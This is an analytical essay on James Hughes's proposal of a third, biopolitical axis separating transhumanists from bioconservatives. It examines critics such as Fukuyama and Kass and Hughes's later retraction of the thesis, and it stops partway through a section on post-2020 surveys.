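# James Hughes's Biopolitics: Transhumanists, Bioconservatives and a Third Political Axis

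## What political axis did Hughes propose, and where did he stand on it?

James Hughes is an American sociologist and bioethicist who taught health policy at Trinity College in Connecticut and directed the World Transhumanist Association in the mid-2000s. In essays, talks and the book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he argued that disputes over technologies that alter human beings were creating a new political division that cut across the existing ones over money and culture.

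Hughes placed transhumanists at one end of the new axis and bioconservatives at the other. Transhumanists hold that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. Bioconservatives, a name that comes mostly from their opponents, oppose such changes or would restrict them heavily, on grounds that range from religion to equality. Hughes called the conflict "biopolitics". A magazine profile, Ford's *The Next Digital Divide* (2005), credited him with coining the word, but Hughes, in *Biopolitics*, counts four meanings of it and traces its use among political scientists back to the 1920s. The philosopher Michel Foucault used it in a different sense from the one here, to mean the management of a population's life and health by those who govern it.

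The scheme grew out of American political disputes of the time. Scottish scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and by 2001 Congress was debating whether to ban cloning human embryos, even for medical research. President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research and set up a President's Council on Bioethics under Leon Kass, a critic of cloning and human enhancement. In Florida, the husband of Terri Schiavo, a permanently unconscious woman, wanted to end her life support, and religious conservatives fought to continue it. Hughes was writing the day after the administration had replaced two council members who defended embryo research. He presented all these disputes, along with the campaign to stop experiments on great apes, as a single political struggle.

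### From two axes to three

Hughes (2002), in *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, started from the claim that two axes defined the politics of industrial countries in the twentieth century. The economic axis runs from supporters to opponents of the welfare state, trade unions, taxation, business regulation and redistribution. The cultural axis divides secular and cosmopolitan supporters of civil liberties and minority rights from nationalists, religious conservatives and opponents of women's equality. Hughes considers each an axis because people's views on one of its issues predicted their views on the others. For example, a person's view of unions was a good guide to their view of taxes, but a poor guide to their view of sexual freedom.

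The economic and cultural axes define four political positions. Social democrats are progressive on both axes, and the New Right is conservative on both. Libertarians are progressive on culture and conservative on economics, so they want the state out of private life and the market. Populists take the opposite positions, favoring redistribution and a traditional culture.

Hughes thought biotechnology was adding a political division that neither existing axis captured. He described the new axis as "not entirely orthogonal" to the others, yet "certainly distinct and independent of them". If two axes are orthogonal, a person's position on one gives no information about their position on the other. Hughes was therefore allowing for some correlation, and claiming only that people's views on tax and religion do not predict well their views on altering human beings. Later in the same essay, after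 describing rival petitions on embryo cloning among both progressives and conservatives, he dropped the qualification and called biopolitics "orthogonal to the pre-existing political landscape".

Hughes expected the older axes to survive, with the new one adding another dimension and some unfamiliar alliances. He thought the new axis was at a very early stage, like the economic politics of left and right in 1864, when Karl Marx helped to found the International Workingmen's Association and intellectuals were defining the opposing sides before mass parties existed. His thesis was therefore a forecast, and for some years nobody could refute it by pointing out that ordinary voters had not yet divided along the new axis.

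By the time of the talk *(Trans)humanism & Biopolitics* (2005), Hughes had sorted the conflict into five disputes, which he set out again in the book chapter *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement* (2009):

- **Who has rights.** Abortion, stem cells, great apes, brain death, and chimeras, which are organisms that mix human and animal cells.
- **Reproduction.** Contraception, fertility treatment, genetic testing, cloning, and changes to the genes that children inherit.
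- **Disability and enhancement.** Prosthetics and cochlear implants at one end, and devices or gene therapies that raise abilities above the normal range at the other.
- **Lifespan.** Treatments for the diseases of old age, and drugs to slow ageing itself.
- **Control of the brain.** Ritalin, Prozac, recreational drugs and brain chips.

In each case transhumanists defend a person's choice to use the technology and bioconservatives want limits. Whether people's views on the five issues correlate is an empirical question, and the first two overlap with the dispute over abortion, which had divided Americans along the cultural axis long before most of them had heard of enhancement. In the 2009 chapter, Hughes places basic abortion rights under the "Culture War" and notes that left-wing bioconservatives agree with him about them. An axis that includes abortion will correlate with the cultural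 axis partly because of how it is defined.

Of the five disputes, the one over rights contains most of the philosophy. Bioconservatives, as Hughes describes them, base rights on humanness, which in his 2002 wording means having human DNA and a beating heart. Hughes would base them on personhood instead, and his 2005 slides define persons as conscious beings who are aware of themselves and have intentions and purposes over time. By this definition, a fetus or a brain-dead patient is human but not a person, and a great ape, a posthuman or an artificial intelligence could be a person. For Hughes, this view of rights connects the five disputes, because someone who thinks that rights attach to minds need not fear that an altered genome or an artificial limb will put a person's rights in doubt.

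Hughes calls the preference for humanness "human-racism". In doing so, he assumes what he has to prove, because defenders of humanness hold that species, unlike skin colour, matters morally. His own test, personhood, also needs a further argument to protect infants, because a newborn does not obviously have purposes over time.

Adding the third axis turns the four-cornered square into a cube with eight corners. In the 2009 chapter, Hughes placed the main groups in American biopolitics at four of these corners.

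| Group | Economic axis | Cultural axis | Biopolitical axis | Among Hughes's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic transhumanists | Progressive | Progressive | Transhumanist | Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics |
| Libertarian transhumanists | Conservative | Progressive | Transhumanist | Foresight Institute |
| Left-wing bioconservatives | Progressive | Progressive | Bioconservative | Center for Genetics and Society |
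| Right-wing bioconservatives | Conservative | Conservative | Bioconservative | Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity |

Hughes's map places economic progressives, economic conservatives and cultural progressives on both sides of the biopolitical divide, but cultural conservatives on only one. Knowing that an American group was culturally conservative was therefore enough to predict its biopolitics, and the new axis's independence depended on disagreements among cultural progressives.

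Two voters might both want higher taxes to pay for public health care and want abortion to stay legal, which puts them at the same point on the two older axes, in the social democrats' corner. They could still disagree if their legislature proposed to ban germline editing, which means changing the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. One voter opposes the ban because she thinks parents should be free to spare a child a disease, or give it a better memory, once a public agency has found the method safe, and that the health service should pay. The other supports the ban because he expects rich families to buy advantages for their children and disabled people to be less accepted. On this bill, she sides with a libertarian who would abolish the health service, and he sides with a churchgoer who would outlaw abortion.

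A pollster could not have predicted from their views on tax or abortion which of them would oppose the ban. For Hughes's thesis to hold, though, such splits must be common, and many issues must divide allies in the same way. The woman who opposes this ban should also tend to favour life extension, brain implants and rights for apes.

### Democratic transhumanism

Hughes proposed the axis in order to defend one position on it, left-wing transhumanism. In the 2002 essay he observed that bioconservatives had formed alliances from right to left, while most transhumanists had until very recently been libertarians, so defenders of enhancement paid little attention to equality. Earlier that year, in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2002) had written that left-wing transhumanism did not yet have a voice or organisation. He identified a forerunner in the Iranian-American futurist F. M. Esfandiary,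 who renamed himself FM-2030 and in the 1970s called his politics "upwing", neither left nor right. FM-2030 wanted to replace work with automation, elected representatives with direct electronic democracy, and nation states with world government.

Hughes called his own position democratic transhumanism. Its premise, given in the mailing-list post *Why democratic transhumanism* (2001), is that the fullest expression of human capabilities is a good, and that liberty, equality and solidarity are means to it. *Citizen Cyborg* argued for the position at length as a "third way" between fear of technology and uncritical enthusiasm for it. The reviewer in Boing Boing's *Humanist transhumanism* (2005) considered this fusion of social democracy with self-determination the book's remarkable achievement. In a talk, *Democratic Transhumanism* (2006), Hughes said the book argued for a social democratic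 stance within transhumanism, and that the movement's task was to create a new society as well as to secure each individual's right to become "their own personal god".

In the 2002 essay, Hughes makes three arguments to the left. First, he says that left-wing opponents of technology confuse a technology with the power relations around it. If biotechnology is suspect because capitalists developed it, so is everything else they developed, and he thinks the left should instead fight for democratic control over its use. Second, he argues that technology can remove some causes of inequality. Publicly provided genetic choice could guarantee children abilities equal to their peers', artificial wombs could spare women the risks of pregnancy, and people able to change their weight, sex or skin colour would suffer less because of them. Third, he complains that a politics of refusal is "boring and depressing",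 and says that the left, which once promised utopia, should again offer projects such as long life for all, the end of work and the settlement of the solar system.

The first of these arguments works only against critics who object to a technology because of where it came from, not against those who think a particular technique would do harm whoever owned it. The second depends on universal access, which sceptical egalitarians doubt will happen.

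Hughes made six arguments to libertarian transhumanists, choosing ones that start from premises they already held. He thought the direct argument, that social democracy makes people better off than a free market, was impossible to settle because it compares existing states with a perfect market that nobody has observed.

Hughes first argues that nanotechnology, engineered organisms and artificial intelligence could do damage on a scale that only governments can guard against, and that no firm can buy insurance against accidentally destroying the biosphere. Second, frightened citizens will demand bans unless they trust a regulator. Third, they will resist enhancement if only the rich can have cleverer and longer-lived children, so national health insurance should cover it. He adds that automation will put many people out of work, and that without a guaranteed income they may start smashing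 machines. Fourth, monopolies and over-generous patents slow research, and restraining them takes law. Fifth, enhanced people will at first be a small and unpopular minority. Libertarians who expect to defend themselves with weapons and superior reflexes will be badly outnumbered, and will need a liberal state that protects minorities.

Last, Hughes accuses libertarian transhumanists of inconsistency. They follow the economist Friedrich Hayek in trusting the market because it evolved without a designer, yet they want to replace evolved bodies with designed ones. This argument is not very strong. Hayek's case against planning is that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, and a person can accept that and still want to redesign their own body. Hughes's arguments about catastrophe and persecution are better because they appeal to things libertarians already fear.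 His arguments about public opinion show at most that redistribution is prudent for transhumanists, not that it is just.

Hughes sets out the resulting programme most clearly in his 2009 chapter, which makes seven demands. Public provision should give everyone access to beneficial biotechnologies. Regulators should test enhancements for safety and effectiveness but stay neutral about the life goals people use them for. Governments should reform drug laws to reflect each drug's measured harm, fund research into the biology of ageing, and roll back patents on the human genome. The law should base rights on cognitive personhood. Health systems should stop distinguishing therapy from enhancement when they decide what to pay for.

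Hughes proposes replacing that distinction with the quality-adjusted life year, a measure that health economists calculate by multiplying years of life by a score for their quality, where 1 is full health. For example, a $30,000 treatment for a disease that gives a patient two more years at a quality of 0.5 yields one quality-adjusted life year. If a drug that slows ageing in healthy people costs the same and yields three, Hughes would have the public plan cover the drug first. A rule that pays only for curing illness would put the treatment first.

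### Who the transhumanists were

Hughes reported two sets of figures on the politics of transhumanists, with opposite results. One comes from the extropians, followers of the philosopher Max More, whose journal *Extropy* had combined transhumanism with a radical faith in free markets. In a poll of their mailing list in February and March 2002, 56% of respondents identified as libertarian or anarchist and 18% as liberal or left. The other comes from the World Transhumanist Association, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom organised in 1997 as a politically broader group. In the 2009 chapter, Hughes says he found in his 2005 survey that progressives outnumbered libertarians by two to one among self-identified transhumanists.

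His own table gives a narrower margin. In *Politics of the WTA* (2006), a message to the extropians' list, Hughes put libertarians at 22% of the 2005 respondents. The left-wing groups in the table, from US-style liberals to communists, add up to 38%, or about 1.7 to one. Hughes's libertarian total includes the 7% who called themselves European liberals, and without them the ratio would be about 2.5 to one. He posted the table to rebut the charge that the association was socialist, so he stressed that the left fell short of 40%. Three years later he used the same survey as evidence that enhancement was compatible with egalitarian politics.

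Since the polls sampled different groups, the drop from 56% to 22% is not evidence that transhumanists moved left between 2002 and 2005. The association's 2003 survey already had libertarians at 23%. The 2005 table does give some support to one part of the three-axis model. People who broadly agreed about enhancement ranged from anarcho-capitalists to communists, about as wide a spread as possible on the economic axis. The table shows little spread on the cultural axis, since conservatives made up 2% and Christian Democrats and the far right both rounded to zero.

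### A libertarian reply

Ronald Bailey reviewed *Citizen Cyborg* in *Trans-Human Expressway*, published in Reason, a magazine Hughes listed among the libertarian transhumanists. Bailey accepted the new axis and went further than Hughes, predicting that it would become the century's chief ideological divide. But he objected to Hughes's social democracy, accusing him of "fetishizing democratic decision-making". Bailey argued that liberal democracies began by keeping questions about the ultimate meaning of life out of politics, and that technologies of birth and death should be kept out too, because a majority may well vote to ban them.

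Bailey had evidence for the worry. Germany, Austria and Norway, which had the strong welfare states Hughes admired, banned the creation of embryonic stem cell lines, while private research stayed legal in the United States. Elected American legislators, not corporations, had ordered the sterilisation of tens of thousands of people in the name of eugenics. The book also proposed giving the United Nations a standing army and the power to tax, and the UN had just passed a resolution against forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity. But Bailey was wrong to list Britain among the countries that outlawed therapeutic cloning and stem cell research, since Britain had permitted both under licence from 2001.

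Hughes mostly answers this in his arguments to libertarians. He argues that publics ban technologies when they see no alternative except a free-for-all, and that a trusted regulator gives them one. He also argues that a private sphere needs a state to defend it, especially for a minority that frightens its neighbours. This explains how regulation might prevent a ban, but it doesn't show that it usually does, and the German case is evidence against it. The 2009 chapter's demand that regulators judge safety but not morality is close to Bailey's own principle, because it stops the majority from deciding the most intimate questions. Hughes and Bailey still disagreed about who should pay, though less than the review's tone suggests. Bailey quotes a passage in which Hughes grants that early use of enhancements by the rich would probably benefit everyone else in the long run, by making the technology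 cheaper and better.

### From "democratic transhumanist" to "technoprogressive"

Hughes soon gave up the name. In a 2009 interview on the website of his think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he said that people in "that space" had adopted "the much more elegant term 'technoprogressive'". The programme barely changed. It still called for universal access to safe therapies, an eventual basic income, and citizenship for all "competent persons", including enhanced animals and sentient machines. Activists restated its core in IEET's *Technoprogressive Declaration* (2014), which holds that human emancipation requires both technological progress and democracy. People who disliked the old name could also join under the new one. A later IEET survey described technoprogressives as mostly secular, left-leaning transhumanists, though some were neither transhumanist nor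 on the left.

Dale Carrico, a Berkeley lecturer whose definition of "technoprogressive" Hughes quotes in the 2009 chapter, disliked the old word. He shared Hughes's support for a basic income but scorned his movement, and titled a 2009 blog post *james hughes flogs for robot cult*. Hughes reports that Carrico also rejected the idea of a relatively autonomous biopolitical axis and saw no reason for technoprogressives to ally with libertarians. Hughes gives Carrico's objection to a separate axis some support when he calls technoprogressivism "merely the consistent application" of long-standing progressive values. If that is right, a consistent progressive's view of enhancement should follow from the values that already place them on the two older axes, and the third axis measures how many progressives apply those values inconsistently.

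## How do Fukuyama, Kass and the left-wing critics of biotechnology fit on the axis?

Hughes usually called the opponents of transhumanism "bio-Luddites" or "bio-fundamentalists" in his 2002 essay, before he settled on "bioconservatives". Hughes (2006) described them as "an incredibly diverse coalition", with the religious right as its backbone, that also included ecologists, feminists, leftists and disability activists. Their diversity alone does not count against the axis, since people also oppose taxes for many different reasons. But if these critics form one pole, their views on one technology should predict their views on others.

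### Fukuyama and the basis of equal rights

Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist, argued at the end of the Cold War that liberal democracy no longer had a serious rival. One of his reasons was that revolutionaries from France to Cambodia had tried to remake people and failed because human nature resisted them. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) and a talk presenting it, he warned that biotechnology could let social engineers succeed by changing human nature itself. He expected drugs to do this before genetic engineering did. He already saw Ritalin as close to an instrument of social control, though the people using it were well-meaning parents and teachers rather than despots.

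Fukuyama's main argument for equality is that people have rights because of characteristics all human beings share, which he calls Factor X. A reviewer in The Christian Century lists them as reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions. Fukuyama says that Americans in 1776 denied political rights to women and black people because they believed these groups lacked the necessary intelligence or emotions. The excluded groups gained rights as others came to see that the differences were superficial. In his view, political equality therefore rests on the observed fact that human beings are similar, which genetic enhancement could make untrue. Rich parents would buy advantages first, and their descendants would inherit them. Thomas Jefferson had written that nature did not create some people with saddles on their backs and others "booted and spurred" to ride them, and Fukuyama feared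 that genetic engineers would create such a division.

A member of Fukuyama's audience objected that people are already born with unequal gifts and that the law treats them as equals anyway. Fukuyama answered that natural advantages are not concentrated in identifiable groups today, and that they fade over the generations. He fears a hereditary caste. In *Transhumanism*, an essay for *Foreign Policy*'s series on the world's most dangerous ideas, Fukuyama (2004) made the stronger claim that equal rights depend on a belief in "a human essence", and that transhumanists want to modify that essence.

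Bostrom (2004), in a reply also titled *Transhumanism*, pointed out that this argument assumes that a single human essence exists, that only beings who have it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would destroy it. Hughes rejects the second assumption. If rights belong to persons, personhood is a threshold, so an enhanced citizen would get no extra votes, just as a citizen with an exceptional memory gets none now. Bostrom (2005) added that posthumans could have dignity of their own without taking any from human beings.

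These replies address the rights enhanced people should have, but do not show that enhanced people would respect everyone else's. Fukuyama's example of 1776 is about powerful men who declared equality and then denied it to others. Hughes would rely on a liberal state and publicly provided enhancement for all. Fukuyama had foreseen that the state might "raise the bottom" in this way, and called it a form of eugenics.

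Basing rights on personhood creates a problem that Fukuyama's theory avoids. A hostile review of *Citizen Cyborg* in Betterhumans (2005) objects that once rights depend on a level of cognition, they are no longer universal human rights, and whoever holds power decides who falls short. The reviewer adds that Hughes's standard would presumably permit infanticide. The objection about power is weaker than the one about infants, because people who base rights on being human must also decide whether an embryo or a brain-dead patient counts. The reviewer also compares Hughes's non-persons to slaves, which turns Hughes's charge of "human-racism" against him.

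Fukuyama's 2004 essay contains a second argument, which equal access would not answer. He says that human traits are linked, and that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. Removing a bad trait may remove a good one too, so he asks for the same humility towards human nature that environmentalists have taught towards the rest of nature. This is a good reason to test thoroughly and to change little at a time. It supports his line between therapy and enhancement less well, since treating pathological jealousy also interferes with these linked traits.

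Fukuyama wanted new agencies to regulate biotechnology, permitting healing and refusing "human redesign". He admitted that this was an unusual demand from someone who thought the Reagan and Thatcher revolutions had mostly been good. To show that such rules can work, he cited South Korea, where parents had used prenatal tests to select sons until 122 boys were born for every 100 girls. After the government began enforcing its existing laws, the ratio became more balanced. He supported a cloning ban that covered research embryos, "not because I am pro-life" but because he saw a cloned embryo as "undeniably human", though he said the British licensing system would also satisfy him.

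Hughes lists Fukuyama among the conservatives on President Bush's bioethics council. According to Hughes's 2009 chapter, right-wing bioconservatives generally act on religious authority, group loyalty and a fear of spiritual pollution. Fukuyama fits this description badly. Hughes might see group loyalty in the "red line" that Fukuyama draws around the human being, but Fukuyama's argument has no religious premise. The subtitle of a law review essay, *Toward a More Communitarian Future*, calls him a "fundamentalist secular humanist". The reviewer in The Christian Century found his Factor X too thin and asked what had become of faith, hope and love.

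### Kass on repugnance, striving and ageing

Leon Kass trained as a physician and biochemist and taught at the University of Chicago. He published his best-known essay in 1997, a few months after the announcement of Dolly's birth. The expanded version, *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998), starts with the words people used about human cloning, such as "grotesque" and "revolting". Kass grants that "revulsion is not an argument", but says that some wrongs horrify people more than any argument can explain. A critic of consensual incest between a father and his adult daughter can cite the genetic risks of inbreeding, but Kass thinks this explanation misses most of what is wrong. He infers that widespread revulsion is evidence of a violation, and that anyone who wants to dismiss it as superstition has to prove that it is.

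He then tries to give reasons for part of the revulsion. The first attempts at human cloning would be experiments on children who could not consent, and Dolly's makers had to transfer 277 nuclei to obtain one living lamb. A clone would also grow up constantly compared with the life of the person who was cloned. Kass's main objection rests on a distinction between begetting and making. A child conceived in the ordinary way unites two family lines in a combination that nobody chose. Parents who select a child's genes treat the child as a product, and he thinks this gives them a despotic power over it. This objection applies to genetic enhancement as well as cloning.

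Critics usually reply by pointing to the history of in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Hughes recalls the "pervasive hysteria" about it in the 1970s, and Kass argued in 1972 that the new methods of reproduction would weaken the support that biological parenthood gives to marriage. By the time of his cloning essay, tens of thousands of Americans were using more than 200 fertility clinics, and most people no longer found this shocking. Kass concedes that people now accept some things they once found repugnant, "though, one must add, not always for the better", and he quotes Dostoevsky's line that man gets used to everything. But if lasting revulsion shows that a practice is wrong, and fading revulsion may only show that people have become coarser, we could never learn that a particular revulsion was mistaken. His conclusion then has to rest on his reasons, the best of which is the contrast between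 begetting and making. He can fairly say that an IVF child still has two genetic parents and a genome that nobody designed.

Kass also argues that his contemporaries lost their resistance to cloning because of the sexual revolution, feminism, the gay rights movement and the acceptance of divorce. His view of biotechnology thus follows closely from his place on the cultural axis. This would be surprising if the biopolitical axis were independent, as Hughes claims.

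Under Bush, Kass brought this outlook to the President's Council on Bioethics, which lasted until 2009. Its report *Beyond Therapy* (2003) extended his concerns to life extension and to drugs for mood and performance, though according to its preface not every member shared every concern. One concern is that a drug can supply a result without the activity that makes it worth having. Kass writes in his covering letter that people want to be happy, but not through a pill that gives happy feelings "without the real loves, attachments, and achievements". A footnote describes a young woman whose boyfriend said he loved her only because he had taken Ecstasy.

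On ageing, the Council compares a life to a symphony, in which the order and pace of the parts matter as well as the length. It argues that people commit themselves to tasks because they know their time is short, and that someone with another century to live might put things off. It adds that slower ageing would change youth too, because the young form their attitudes from what they expect later. Hughes calls the insistence that old people "get sick and die on time" "profoundly ageist". A more direct reply is that a person who will die at 160 also has limited time. The Council also concedes that it is hard to determine how the enormous rise in average lifespans in the twentieth century affected people's view of their own future.

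Hughes (2006) was wrong to complain that the President's Council on Bioethics took none of the arguments for an extra fifty years of life seriously in *Beyond Therapy*. The Council calls the case for longer life a moral one, and possibly strong enough "to overwhelm any possible objections", before it turns to the worries. It also discusses unequal access and grants that the poor often gain once new products become cheap, but it regards access as secondary. It uses an old joke, "The food is contaminated, but why are my portions so small?", to describe people who call a technology dehumanising and then demand an equal share of it.

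### What Kass's Council recommended

In the 2009 chapter, Hughes writes that Kass "stacked" the Council with conservatives and then led it to recommend "that using embryos in research should be criminalized". The Council's 2002 report, *Human Cloning and Human Dignity*, recommended something much narrower. The members unanimously opposed cloning to produce children but were divided on cloning embryos for research. When they considered research cloning alone, seven would have permitted it under regulation, seven would have banned it, and three wanted a moratorium. In the final recommendations, ten members supported a four-year moratorium and seven supported regulated research.

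Hughes's charge has some basis, because the moratorium would have made research cloning illegal for a time. But it would have lapsed after four years unless Congress acted, and it covered only cloned embryos. Private laboratories could have kept creating embryos by IVF for research, and federally funded work on approved stem cell lines would have continued. Hughes's description fits Kass's personal position better. In *Preventing a Brave New World*, Kass had endorsed a House bill to ban all human cloning. PBS (2002) reported that the Council's split appeared to undercut Bush's push for a permanent ban. According to Christianity Today's *Cloning* (2002), some conservatives were disappointed, while the Christian bioethicist Nigel Cameron thought the report showed that the panel was not a tool of the political right.

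Members also disagreed publicly, in personal statements that the President's Council on Bioethics printed with the report. The biologist Elizabeth Blackburn argued that a moratorium meant to gain information would stop the only research that could provide it. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga rejected most of the report's moral reasoning and was surprised that Bush had announced his own view of cloning before the members voted. The physician Daniel Foster also opposed the moratorium but called the deliberations "serious, open and collegial". The administration's decision to drop Blackburn in 2004 strengthened Hughes's complaint about the membership. But he was wrong about the recommendation itself, and the Betterhumans reviewer who accused him of "rank caricature" of opponents such as Kass had a point.

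### The left-wing critics and their allies

Left-wing opponents of biotechnology worried mainly about inequality, corporate power and a return of eugenics. Jeremy Rifkin, a former socialist activist, founded the Foundation on Economic Trends in the late 1970s and campaigned against patents on DNA. The Center for Genetics and Society in San Francisco opposed what it called "techno-eugenics". It feared that parents buying traits for their children could bring back, through the market, the hereditary ranking that governments had once pursued by sterilisation. Hughes puts all these critics in his left-wing bioconservative corner. He says concern for equality, liberty and the public good motivates them, "at least putatively".

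Some people in this corner also had other reasons. The environmental writer Bill McKibben argued in *Enough* (2003) that a child engineered to run fast could never know how much of a victory was her own, which is close to the Council's worry about achievement. In 2001 the law professors George Annas and Lori Andrews called for a treaty to make cloning and inheritable genetic changes a "crime against humanity". In a later article with Rosario Isasi, they predicted that posthumans would regard ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary people might strike first. Like Fukuyama, they feared a division of the species. Ronald Bailey quotes the article in Reason's *Transhumanism*, his reply to Fukuyama.

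Rifkin believed, as Hughes did, that biotechnology would rearrange politics. In a 2001 article that Hughes quotes, Rifkin wrote that the embryo debate "already is loosening the old political allegiances and categories". By then he had united Catholic conservatives with feminists against surrogate motherhood, and Greens with the Christian right against gene patents. Hughes called such alliances "fusion" biopolitics.

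The cloning petition was Rifkin's most prominent attempt. More than a hundred bioethicists and progressive activists signed it. Hughes says that by signing they implicitly endorsed a Republican bill to make cloning embryos for research a crime. According to him, supporters of the research then contacted many of the signers and found that they "had no idea" they had endorsed this. His account comes from one side of the dispute, and he later dated the episode to 2001, although his essay from the time and Ford's article both point to 2002. If he is right about the signers, the petition is poor evidence of a new alliance, because many of them did not knowingly join one.

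In 2003 Andrews and Cameron founded the Institute on Biotechnology and the Human Future in Chicago, with about a dozen prominent progressives and a dozen religious conservatives. Hughes called it the first fusion organisation of its kind. By 2009 he listed it as "largely defunct", and said that Cameron's Center on Nanotechnology and Society, which he classed with the religious groups, had replaced it. The conservatives had other institutions to return to. Hughes (2006) cites an estimate by the Women's Bioethics Project that the Christian right had spent tens of millions of dollars on bioethics since 2002. In 2006 religious groups campaigned against a federal grant for work on the ethics of genetic enhancement research. They borrowed the left's language and called it "Nazi eugenics", but every organisation Hughes names in the campaign was from the religious right.

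### Would fair access satisfy them?

Suppose a regulator finds a memory drug safe and a public health service offers it free to every adult. A critic who objected only to danger and inequality would have little left to oppose, except perhaps the manufacturer's profits. Fukuyama's argument about caste would not apply, because nobody inherits the effects of a pill, but he would ask what else the drug changes in the mind. Kass would still object. The President's Council on Bioethics states that fair distribution would leave a disquiet about using such powers "in the first place or at all". McKibben would probably agree with Kass. If the health service offered a genetic change that children inherit, Annas and Andrews would want to prosecute the doctors, even if the treatment were safe and fairly distributed.

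The critics therefore divide over whether enhancement itself is wrong or only its likely use, and this division does not follow left and right. Hughes could answer that people belong together on an axis if they take the same side, whatever their reasons, as business owners and religious conservatives both vote against taxes. That answer works while legislators are deciding whether to ban something, but the critics' different reasons lead to different votes once legislators ask who should pay for an enhancement or which purposes a regulator should allow. Even on research cloning, Kass wanted a ban, while Fukuyama could accept a British licence.

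Hughes treats the bioconservatives as more than one group when he looks for allies. In the 2009 chapter, he argues that independent regulation and universal health care could meet the left-wing critics' concerns about safety and fairness, but he expects no common programme with people who revere human uniqueness. Some of those he calls left bioconservatives would then differ from him mainly in doubting that universal access will come.

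## Did a separate axis appear, and why did Hughes decide that it had not?

Hughes presented the third axis as a forecast, so later events could show whether he was right. For the forecast to succeed, people's views on different enhancements would have to correlate, so that someone who accepts embryo editing also tends to accept brain implants and drugs against ageing. Without that correlation, there would be only separate disputes. People's economic and cultural views would also have to predict this shared attitude poorly, because otherwise the third axis would not be distinct from the older ones. Finally, parties or movements would have to organise around it, as they had around unions and abortion.

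### Measuring independence

Suppose a pollster asks 100 left-wing and 100 right-wing voters whether the law should let doctors edit embryos. If 50 in each group say yes, the correlation between political side and opinion is 0, so knowing how people vote does not help the pollster guess their answers.

If 70 of the 100 left-wing voters and 30 of the 100 right-wing voters say yes, the correlation is 0.4. To calculate it, the pollster multiplies the two numbers that fit the pattern, 70 left-wing supporters and 70 right-wing opponents, to get 4,900, then subtracts the product of the two that break it, 30 times 30, or 900. The pollster divides the resulting 4,000 by 10,000, which is the square root of the product of the four totals (left, right, supporters and opponents, each 100). A pollster who guessed every answer from the voter's political side would be right 70% of the time instead of 50%.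 Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in opinion that political side accounts for, which here is only 16%.

To establish a new axis, the pollster would have to find a correlation of 0 and also ask the same voters about another issue, such as brain implants. If 40 of the 50 left-wing supporters of editing accepted implants but only 10 of the 50 left-wing opponents did, and the right divided in the same way, the two opinions would be correlated with each other and political side would predict neither.

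Hughes allowed for some correlation with the older axes but never settled whether 0.4 would be too much. A sensible test is to repeat the calculation for an issue that everybody places on the cultural axis, such as abortion. If embryo editing divides the two sides as sharply as abortion does, it is no more independent of that axis than abortion is.

### Hughes's retraction

Hughes (2020) withdrew the forecast in *Technopolitics is Not Beyond Left and Right After All*, a month after Joe Biden defeated Donald Trump. He wrote that the culture wars had absorbed the third dimension. In his account, the 2008 recession made inequality and austerity central to politics again. Social democratic parties had spent two decades courting socially liberal professionals, and were losing culturally conservative workers to right-wing populists. Disputes about science then followed the same divide. The left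 defended the teaching of evolution, treated climate change as urgent and supported embryonic stem cell research, while the right took the opposite positions. After 2016 the populist right also turned against universities, experts and the federal agencies that employ scientists.

Hughes attributes the alignment between cultural views and views on technology to education, which he considers the main driver of cultural progressivism. Educated and affluent people expect to benefit from new technology and put more trust in scientists and regulators. If education shapes both sets of views, they will go together.

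His figures come mostly from surveys about work. In 2016, 53% of Americans with a college degree thought technology had increased their opportunities to advance, compared with a third of those with no college education. In 2018, 38% of people with postgraduate education said automation had helped workers in general, while 19% of those without a college degree said so. He adds that belief in the need for lockdowns and masks became "highly partisan" during the Covid pandemic, and that people were attacked and killed for wearing masks.

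He stated the conclusion more bluntly a few years later in *Technological progress, unemployment and universal basic income*, an interview with Vilaça, Karasinski and Rueda (2024). The problem with *Citizen Cyborg*, he said, was that "there is no third dimension of politics". He had expected to see fascist, socially conservative and Christian conservative transhumanists alongside the libertarians and social democrats, but "it didn't turn out to work that way". He said that the more cosmopolitan people were about sexuality, race, nation and religion, the more likely they were to think artificial intelligence or genetic engineering at least manageable.

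### Problems with the retraction

Much of this evidence does not concern altering human beings. A warehouse worker who says automation has not helped workers may be describing the warehouse accurately and still want a drug that slows ageing. A voter who objects to a mask rule is objecting to a government order. Hughes had also widened the subject from "biopolitics" to a "technopolitics" that included climate change and public health rules. Widening it made it easier to show that the culture wars had absorbed the field, because many of the added disputes were already part of them.

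Hughes supports the claim with a new Navigator Research poll that sorted American voters by their answers to five economic and five cultural questions. In the poll, 46% of the electorate fell in the progressive corner, and conservatives were united on culture but divided on economics. These results show that the two old axes still describe American voters well, but they cannot rule out a third, because the questions covered only economics and culture.

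He does cite two more relevant studies, and says that education, scientific knowledge and religiosity strongly predict people's views of gene therapies and brain-computer interfaces. But he also reports a Pew Research Center finding that weakens his explanation. Education and affluence predict optimism about existing technologies, such as laser eye surgery and cosmetic dentistry, better than they predict attitudes to brain chips and genetic enhancement, the technologies that *Citizen Cyborg* was about.

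In the essay, Hughes also says the three-dimensional framework "still works to position intellectuals" on subjects from bioethics to nuclear power. So in 2020 he gave up a prediction about voters and parties but kept the description of thinkers and campaigners that he had started from. The remark in the interview leaves out this distinction.

The interview also uses a harder test than the original thesis did. Finding transhumanists in every corner of the cube formed by the three axes would be good evidence that the third axis is independent of the other two, but Hughes never had that evidence. Even in 2009, when he was still defending the axis, his map showed no cultural conservatives on the transhumanist side.

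### What surveys have found since 2020

Pew Research Center soon produced better evidence than Hughes had used. Rainie, Funk and colleagues (2022), in *AI and Human Enhancement*, surveyed 10,260 American adults in November 2021. About half of them (5,107) answered questions on three enhancements: brain chips for faster thinking, editing embryos to lower a baby's risk of serious disease, and robotic exoskeletons that make manual workers stronger.

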